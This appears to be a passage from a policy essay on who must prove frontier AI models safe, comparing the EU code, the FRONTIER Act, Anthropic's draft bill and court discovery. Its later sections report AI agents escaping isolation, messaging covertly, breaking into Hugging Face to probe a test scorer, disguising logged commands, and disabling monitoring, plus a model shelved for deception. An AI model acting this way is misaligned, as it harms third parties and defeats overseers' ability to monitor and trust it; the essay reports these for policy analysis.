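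Of all the measures in force, the code comes closest to requiring a safety case. A signatory must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, add a safety margin for problems such as poor elicitation, and go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. It then sends a report justifying that finding in detail to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which is what Barrett and colleagues wanted from DeepMind.

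The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, and in some cases up to 15 business days later. The model can go on sale without the AI Office's approval. The developer of Model M would therefore have to convince itself that the model was safe enough, and would have to convince the regulator only if the regulator objected. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests and require a provider to restrict or recall a model, but if it does nothing, Model M stays on sale. This is stricter than SB 53 because the developer has to reach a conclusion about safety and defend it. It is more lenient than the rule for new drugs, which a company can't sell until the regulator approves them.

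### What the US government did in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top AI models up to 30 days before their release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Under the order's terms, a developer could release its model even if it proved nothing or declined to take part.

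Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, a commentary on Anthropic's Fable model, similarly concluded that, on paper, Anthropic should have felt free to release Fable without explicit approval. In the commentary's view, though, common sense suggested otherwise, because the company was in several bitter disputes with the administration, including one over the Department of War's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

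On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

Export-control law gives a company little opportunity to contest the evidence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on hearings and judicial review. The Commerce Department therefore did not have to show Anthropic its evidence or persuade a judge that the models were dangerous. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers, but neither argument is directly about the quality of the evidence of danger. OpenAI was in an even weaker position because it had agreed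 to a request and so had no order to appeal.

The voluntary testing framework is no more open. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were still withholding its details in early November, so outsiders could not tell what a developer would have to show.

The June action fits none of the four cases. In each of them, the party that wants an early decision has to point to evidence of its own or a gap in the other side's. Here the Commerce Department was both the challenger and the decision-maker, and the law did not require it to point to either. The government may have had excellent evidence, but the procedure would have let it act without any.

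### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would replace this kind of improvised action with a formal procedure. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July. Developers would produce the evidence for routine outside assessments, and the government would have to justify any emergency orders.

**Routine assessment.** Any developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report by the time of release that includes its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. As in California, the report doesn't have to show that the model is safe. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the government. The verifier would have access to unredacted records,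 systems and staff, and would report at least every six months to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its review would cover internal use as well as release.

The verifier must judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is close to comparing *pH* with (1 − *p*)*B*, but the bill gives no figure for *H* and does not specify how sure the verifier must be. Two honest verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about Model M because one estimated the harm from a catastrophe to be ten times greater than the other did.

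Since each company chooses its verifier, it could pick one that takes a relaxed view of *H*. The bill's rules on conflicts of interest would not prevent this, because they cover only financial interests. The bill would reduce the risk by requiring the Under Secretary to approve a verifier's methods before licensing it, and to revoke the licence if models it verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

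An unfavourable assessment does not by itself stop a release. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is adequate. The bill sets fines for refusing access, filing nothing or misrepresenting the facts, but not for releasing a model that the verifier considers too risky. However, the Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. The verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, and must then do so within 72 hours.

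**Emergency orders.** The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, certain crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

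The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, based only on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close. Suppose the Secretary serves such an order on the developer of Model M:

1. On day 0 the order takes effect, and Model M goes offline.
2. The developer has until day 10 to ask for a hearing.
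3. If it asks on day 10, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by day 40.
4. The provisional order expires no later than day 45. To keep Model M offline, the Secretary must by then have issued a final order, with a written finding that states the facts and reasons.
5. The final order expires after 90 days, on day 135 at the latest. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date.

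Release is therefore the default if the Secretary does nothing. The Secretary can't restart the clock with a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different. The government must justify the restriction again at each renewal, which also settles who must prove what here after circumstances change. A developer can apply at any time to have an order lifted sooner and must get an answer within 14 days, but the bill doesn't specify who carries the burden of proof on that application.

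At the hearing, the Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and "bear the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order". This is the third of the four cases, in which a challenger with the burden asks for an early decision. The burden may be much lighter than it sounds, because the bill does not define "adequate evidence". In federal contracting rules, the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief that something has happened, which is well below a preponderance of the evidence. The Secretary also decides whether the burden has been met, although a hearing officer appointed by the Secretary may conduct the hearing.

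A developer that loses can go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but must wait for a final order unless it has a constitutional claim. The model normally stays offline in the meantime. The judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The developer has to show there that the Secretary acted unreasonably, and evidence that Model M is probably safe might not be enough.

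It is also unclear what the Secretary has to prove. Suppose everyone agrees that there is a 10% chance that Model M can help a novice build a biological weapon. That evidence falls far short if the Secretary must prove that Model M has this ability, but it may be complete proof if the Secretary must prove only a "material risk". The second reading fits the text better, and it would let the government win on evidence that would fail in an ordinary lawsuit. The word "imminent" may not add much to what the Secretary must prove, since the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A risk could be present from the day of release even if no attack were likely for a year.

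Overall, the FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the government but keeps the standard low. Kaplow's analysis shows that this combination can be as strict as putting the burden on the developer. This seems reasonable for a short emergency order. It is harder to defend when the government renews an order several times, because there has been time to gather better evidence by then, and the bill provides no new hearing before a renewal.

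The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it could in June. It might still cite another ground, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, and a court would have to decide what the real reason was.

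In exchange, the bill would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples. The bill would also protect verifiers from most lawsuits. Somebody injured in a catastrophe would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could not obtain documents from the verifier until the verifier had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

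### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic proposed a policy framework in June 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company thought transparency alone was no longer enough. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, based on that framework.

Anthropic's bill has harm thresholds similar to those in the FRONTIER Act but a different procedure for blocking a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only by going to federal court, where the department itself would have to argue for the order. No other agency or official could suspend a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would decide every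 question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators. This is also the third of the four cases, but here the challenger has to convince a judge who considers the evidence afresh. If the department proved nothing, the model would stay available.

Critics objected to how the draft would have the court weigh the two errors. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public (*B* in the formula). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft does not require it to consider the harm to the public from leaving the model available (*H*). A sensible judge would probably consider *H* anyway, because the department has to show a catastrophic risk to get that far, but a developer could argue that *H* is irrelevant because the draft lists only *B*.

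The evidence might also be poor. Evaluators would certify themselves, without the licences that the FRONTIER Act requires, and the companies could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. An evaluator would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the Commerce Department would then have to build a separate case. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and keep state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim therefore concluded that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. But he thought the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment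 and automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the criticism, and Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces his reply and answers it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial, that the law should guard against its abuse, and that courts should therefore "apply a meaningful standard". He compared the procedure to existing ones for urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He also accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power when it is needed, and promised to keep discussing it. Anthropic conceded that the provisions on state law were not precise enough and said it would rewrite them.

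Cimino added that the draft would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place. That seems to conflict with a rule that no other agency may suspend a model, unless the rule covers only suspensions on grounds set out in the draft. The rule's scope matters because the government used export controls in June.

Mowshowitz objected that workplace and chemical dangers are ordinary, while mistakes with frontier AI may be permanent. He concluded that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. In his view the government already does this, but its ad hoc approach has damaged relations with allies and made American technology look unreliable. He also noted that even the workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order without notice to the employer.

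The formula supports him on the first few weeks, at least for some releases. Suppose *B* is the loss from keeping a safe model off the market for a year and the harm, *H*, is 100 times *B*, so the threshold for blocking the model is about 1%. The loss from blocking it for 45 days is about an eighth of *B*. If the developer is about to publish the weights, all of *H* is at stake on the first day, and the threshold for a 45-day order falls to about 0.12%. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off later, so a short delay prevents only part of the harm and the threshold falls by less.

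Anthropic would benefit from a weak rule, but its concern about abuse is also justified, because a government that can take down a model on its word alone can do so to punish a critic. Letting a judge issue a temporary order within a day or two, on a low standard, and then decide the case properly within weeks would address most of both concerns. Neither bill quite does this. The FRONTIER Act doesn't involve a judge until there is a final order, and the critics' account of Anthropic's draft suggests the department would face a full contest from the start.

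### Other proposals in Congress

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a different approach. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported in September that their bill would create a "duty of care" requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), companies would also have to demonstrate that they were taking reasonable precautions, and the Secretary of Commerce might get the power to request proof.

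This would put the burden on the developer when a challenger asks, which is the second of the four cases. But a developer can show that it took reasonable precautions more easily than it can show that a model is safe. The developer of Model M might meet its duty by testing the model carefully and following the best practice of the time, and still miss the dangerous capability.

The senators also wanted the government to be able to block a release. A company could then challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If so, the government would act first and the developer would have to sue, as under the FRONTIER Act but not under Anthropic's draft. The negotiators had published no text, so the standard of proof was open. By the end of September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*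 (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as saying that any committee vote on a bill would have to wait until after the November election.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create only a burden of production. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme for advanced AI systems. Developers could not deploy a system without taking part and handing over whatever the department requested, which could include the code, training data and weights. A developer that deployed without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. But the developer would not have to pass the tests. If the department found that Model M could help a novice build a weapon, it could report this to Congress but could not block the release. The rule resembles the "no data, no market" principle of REACH, except that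 the government would run tests itself instead of relying on what companies filed.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework with a similar gap. The framework would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to evaluate each frontier model before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. The 1938 drug law also allowed a product to be sold if the regulator missed its deadline, though examiners could restart the review period.

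The Future of Life Institute's proposal of 4 December goes further than any of these. It would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The institute's summary does not specify who would have to be satisfied with the results, or to what standard. In *Vision into Action*, an earlier set of recommendations to the Senate, the institute explicitly said that the developer should carry the burden of proving that a system is suitable for release, and that auditors should be able to prohibit a release.

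*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) would stop the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. During the pause, evidence from developers would make no difference because nobody would be there to assess it. The ban would be permanent for superintelligent systems, which the bill defines partly as those that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and this amounts to treating *H* as infinite.

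### The main measures compared

| Measure | Who must produce evidence | Who must persuade whom | What happens if nobody does | Closest of the four cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | The developer, in public reports | Nobody before release; the state must prove a violation in court | Release, with a possible fine | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | The developer | The developer must justify its decision to the AI Office but needs no approval | Release, with possible fines or a later recall | Burden on developer, developer asks (only for an exemption from extra duties) |
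| June 2026 executive order (voluntary) | Nobody | Nobody | Release | None |
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | Nobody outside the government | The Commerce Department needs to persuade only itself | Release, unless the department acts | None |
| FRONTIER Act, routine assessment (bill) | The largest developers, to a licensed verifier | Nobody has to approve a release | Release | None |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order (bill) | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary, at a hearing that the Secretary decides; the developer can then try to persuade a court that the order is unlawful | The order expires and the model returns | Burden on challenger, challenger asks |
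| Anthropic's draft (unofficial text) | The Commerce Department | The department must persuade a federal court | Release | Burden on challenger, challenger asks |
| Senate talks (no published text) | The developer, if the Secretary of Commerce asks | The developer must show the Secretary that its precautions are reasonable | Unsettled | Burden on developer, challenger asks |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | The developer, to the Department of Energy | Nobody | No release without taking part in the tests | None |
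| AI Threat Prevention Act (proposal) | Independent testers | Not specified in the summary | No release without testing | Depends on who must be persuaded |

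## Court evidence-gathering and what is missing before deployment

Under most of these laws and bills, a challenger outside the government can't demand evidence from the developer, although it could in a lawsuit. The *Celotex* rule is tolerable in court because a party that loses for lack of evidence has already had a chance to get it from the other side. Mrs Catrett could question Celotex and ask for its records, and the sales records that helped save her claim came from the company.

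### What a party can demand in a lawsuit

Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, either side in a lawsuit can seek any information relevant to a claim or defence, unless a privilege protects it or the effort would be out of proportion to the case. A party can request documents and data, and ask to inspect or test things the other side has. The other side normally has 30 days to respond and must state whether it is withholding anything. A party can also send up to 25 written questions, which the other side must answer under oath.

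A party's failure to answer a question is meaningful only if the question reached that party. In the U.S. Supreme Court case, Brennan noted that Celotex had based its first motion on the premise that it had sent Mrs Catrett a second set of questions. It had not sent them, which was apparently why it withdrew the motion.

Each side can also take up to ten depositions without special permission, normally of up to seven hours each. If the witness is a company, the party requesting the deposition lists the topics, and the company must send someone who has found out what it knows about them. An engineer testifying for the developer of Model M therefore couldn't end the questioning by saying that another team had run the tests. Each side can use subpoenas to exercise most of these powers over people and organizations outside the lawsuit, such as a laboratory the developer hired.

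Judges can enforce all of this by ordering a party to answer and making it pay for the dispute. Once a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must preserve the relevant evidence. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from its opponent, the judge can decide the whole case against it.

Under Rule 56(d), a nonmovant that cannot yet answer a summary judgment motion can file a sworn statement explaining why, and the judge may then deny the motion, postpone it or allow more discovery. Courts generally expect the statement to identify the missing facts, explain why they would matter and show that the party has not simply been slow. Suppose a challenger swears that the developer of Model M ran a trial with 40 novices in May and has refused to hand over the results. A judge would probably wait for them, but probably not if the challenger swore only that such a trial might exist.

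### The nearest equivalents before a release

| In court | Nearest equivalent before a release | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Document requests | Reports that a law or company policy requires; requests from the EU AI Office | A private challenger cannot ask for anything more |
| Written questions under oath | Questionnaires, such as the checklist OpenAI answered for METR about GPT-5 | The answers are voluntary and unsworn |
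| Depositions | Conversations with staff during an outside evaluation; whistleblowers | Nobody has to talk to the evaluator |
| Subpoenas | Investigations by state and federal officials | Officials usually begin after an incident |
| Sanctions for destroying evidence | The EU code's requirement to keep safety records for ten years | A private challenger cannot enforce it |
| Delay under Rule 56(d) | A developer's own decision to postpone | An outside tester cannot stop the clock |
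| An opponent with a stake | Internal dissenters and outside testers; under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers | They usually depend on the developer for access, work or pay |
| A neutral judge | The developer's board or safety committee | It is ruling on its own company's product |
| A public record | Published test results and risk reports | The developer decides much of what to leave out |

The lack of any equivalent to Rule 56(d) may be the most serious gap. In court, the judge decides when to rule on a party's request for an early ruling, but a developer chooses its own launch date. A tester who needs another month can complain in public but cannot make the developer wait.

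Review before deployment also lacks an opposing party. A plaintiff's lawyer gains by finding what the defendant overlooked. An outside evaluator may be just as able and more careful, but gains nothing comparable by embarrassing the company and may not be invited back. A court's public record also helps people who were not in the case. Judge Chhabria explained in his *Kadrey* opinion what evidence other authors should bring next time, whereas the next challenger would learn very little from a developer's private decision to release Model M.

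### How much outside testers get to see

No US law in force gives an outside tester the right to examine a frontier model before its release. METR and the two government institutes, CAISI in the US and the AI Security Institute in the UK, are not regulators and work by agreement with the developers. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release.

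The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing.

A shorter test is less likely to find a dangerous capability. Suppose testers have a 1.5% chance each day of discovering a dangerous model's capability. Their chance of finding it is about 7% within five days and about 60% within 60 days. If the probability that the model is dangerous was 20% before testing, five days without a finding lower it only to 18.8%, while 60 days lower it to 9.2%. Real testers don't find things at a constant rate, but a developer that allows only a week of testing is asking for very little evidence.

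A tester's depth of access to the model matters as much as the time allowed for testing. A tester who can only send questions to the finished product learns what an ordinary user would learn. The tester needs the model's written reasoning, to check for deliberate underperformance, and a version that doesn't refuse requests, to see what refusals would otherwise hide.

OpenAI gave METR deeper access by letting it see GPT-5's reasoning, on the condition that OpenAI's communications and legal teams approve METR's report before publication. This was probably a good trade for the public, since METR learned things it could not have learned otherwise, but it gave OpenAI a power over the report that a defendant in court doesn't have over the plaintiff's brief.

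The European Union's Code of Practice is stricter. Its signatories generally must use independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. The code suggests at least 20 business days as a rough guide for most evaluations. At the invented rate above, testers with 20 days would find the capability in about a quarter of the models that had it.

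### What the EU AI Office can compel

The EU AI Act comes closer to discovery than anything in the United States. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any further information needed to check its compliance with the Act. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. A scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to make such a request.

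Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model directly when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access through the provider's API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

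The Commission, as regulator, can request documents, ask written questions and carry out inspections, with a penalty for refusing. It cannot put company staff under oath, and it is uncertain how far its powers apply to a model that the developer has not yet put on the market. Enforcement began only a few months ago, so little is known yet about how the Commission will use these powers.

A private challenger has much less power to obtain evidence. Companies that build products on somebody else's model have a right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, and a complaint can lead to an investigation, but the challenger cannot demand the documents itself.

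### Employees who report a danger

The public often has to rely on employees who choose to speak, rather than on depositions, and employees have not always been free to speak. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone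 who uses it.

If the employee sues over retaliation, the statute divides the burden of proof. The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. This is sensible because the employer knows why it punished the employee, while the employee usually has to guess.

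European law has a similar rule. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered reports of violations of the AI Act. If a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the harm is presumed to be retaliation, and the employer has to prove another reason for it.

Neither law makes whistleblowing a substitute for discovery. A whistleblower can describe what they saw but can't order a new test, and an engineer outside the safety team may not qualify for California's protection. Nobody will report a weak test, either, if everyone at the company believes it was a good one.

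### What METR learned about the Hugging Face break-in

Outsiders got an unusually close look at a developer's evidence, but only after the July break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning.

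OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, which staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set, which led them to revise and expand their report substantially. The exchange resembled discovery working well, except that OpenAI could have stopped after two days.

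The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI must break into software through a particular weakness. Many had received tasks that an error had made impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. This finding corrected a simpler account of the motive. KQED, following OpenAI's explanation, reported that the models thought Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test, and The Decoder reported that they had gone to steal solutions. A developer that responded only by hiding its answer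 keys better would not have addressed the agents' main motive.

Some of the evidence was unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised at least one command as a different one. The investigators found only small experiments and no sign that agents had rewritten the record on a large scale. A threat of sanctions might deter a person from altering evidence, but it has no obvious effect on an AI agent. The practical remedy is to require developers to keep logs where their agents cannot access them.

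The volume of transcripts was also a problem. Even if each of the 1,300 transcripts were only a million tokens long, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours to read them all, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. Many were several times longer. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, although instances of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it was often too charitable towards the agents, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

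OpenAI also set the investigation's limits. It chose the period covered, which ended on 13 July, before agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators agreed to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said it had closed the model to its own researchers too.

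OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the broad terms of the visit. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' original reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, and they paraphrased others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they had noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

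In the most revealing passage, a footnote, the investigators write that they knew a critical report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this "impacted judgment calls" while they were drafting and negotiating redactions. They deserve credit for admitting this. They stand by their substantive findings, and there is no reason to think the findings are wrong. But an opposing lawyer wouldn't face the same pressure, because lawyers don't depend on the other side to invite them back.

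The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. US air crash investigations offer a stronger model, because the National Transportation Safety Board can compel airlines to provide evidence and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. An airline therefore has less reason to fear that cooperating will cost it money in court, although the board's factual findings can still help plaintiffs.

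### California's suit against OpenAI

State officials could seek evidence on their own initiative. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's law against deceptive business practices. The announcement came after several states had written to the company asking for transparency (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) shows how much an official can demand without filing a lawsuit. Its 16 requests cover all documents about the break-in and the testing that led to it, a detailed description of the safety measures, and the name of every employee who had ever raised a concern about the safety of model testing. Investigators can use those names to find the best witnesses, though some of the employees may have preferred to stay anonymous. OpenAI also had to preserve relevant records, identify who had destroyed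 any that no longer existed, and attach a sworn statement about its response.

California followed at the end of September, when the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena as part of a formal investigation of the break-in. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, noted that the subpoena came a day after reports of a likely escalation in the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

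On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs that they were escaping, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The suit relies on California's unfair competition law and public nuisance law, not on SB 53.

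The complaint also illustrates how compulsory questions can bring out undisclosed incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public had heard about no more than a third of them. A challenger relying on OpenAI's publications could not have known that its record was badly incomplete.

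The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered a subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the company engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and published detailed technical and independent reports. He also says the suit singles OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

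The judge in the lawsuit can settle that disagreement. In California a plaintiff can usually start sending document requests ten days after serving the defendant. Bonta's office can also depose OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI can ask what evidence the state has. The case is at a very early stage. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), published on 23 November, describes Bonta's comments on the filing but no further step in court.

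The Celotex rule will not help OpenAI much in this court. In *Aguilar v. Atlantic Richfield* (2001), California's Supreme Court held that a defendant seeking summary judgment must present evidence and may not simply point out that the plaintiff has none. The plaintiff's own empty discovery answers can serve as that evidence, so the rule is close to Steinman's proposal. OpenAI would have to ask the state for its evidence and show the judge the state's answers.

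If the state wins, the judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models. The penalties could be small. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the unfair competition law, so if the judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, which could produce a far larger sum.

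All of this became available after agents had already broken into another company. The FTC can demand information without such an incident. Section 6(b) of its founding statute lets it order companies to answer questions for a general study, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. It used this power in September 2025 to question OpenAI, Meta and others about companion chatbots. However, such studies tend to be slow, and the FTC cannot use them to hold back a model's release.

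The suit may also make companies less willing to publish what goes wrong. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's announcement in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The state would have had less to quote if OpenAI had kept quiet. That is a good argument for requiring incident reports, because companies would then gain less by staying silent.

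### When the developer is party, witness and judge

A developer's own safety tests sometimes lead it to cancel a release. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

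OpenAI wanted to sell the model, supplied the evidence about it and made the decision. The result is still fairly credible because OpenAI gave up a product launch. Courts are likewise more willing to trust a statement that hurts the person making it, because people rarely make up such statements.

The same reasoning does not apply when a developer approves its own model. If OpenAI had decided that GPT-6.1 Astra just met the standard, the public would have seen an ordinary release, and nobody outside the company would have known how close the decision was or whether OpenAI had adjusted the standard to fit the result. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An outside challenger who wanted to compare it with the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra would have had no right to the earlier model's test results.

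This case is evidence that internal review can stop a release, which some critics doubt. But we can't tell from it how often internal review approves a model it should have stopped.

### Safety cases written by the side that wants approval

A safety case has the same weakness, because the developer who writes it wants the model approved. The worst known example comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, most likely because fuel had leaked onto a hot air pipe. All 14 people on board died.

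BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft less than two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people working on it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and treated the document as paperwork. BAE presented the work to its customer as finished without making clear that it had left over 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading the reports.

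Having a reviewer was therefore not enough. QinetiQ had no reason to want BAE to fail, and it did not check very carefully. A plaintiff's lawyer with the same file would probably have counted the open hazards right away.

The engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) argued more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and explain away the rest, even if they are honest. She recommended that analysts instead try to show how the system could be unsafe. She also pointed out that there was little solid evidence that safety cases improve safety.

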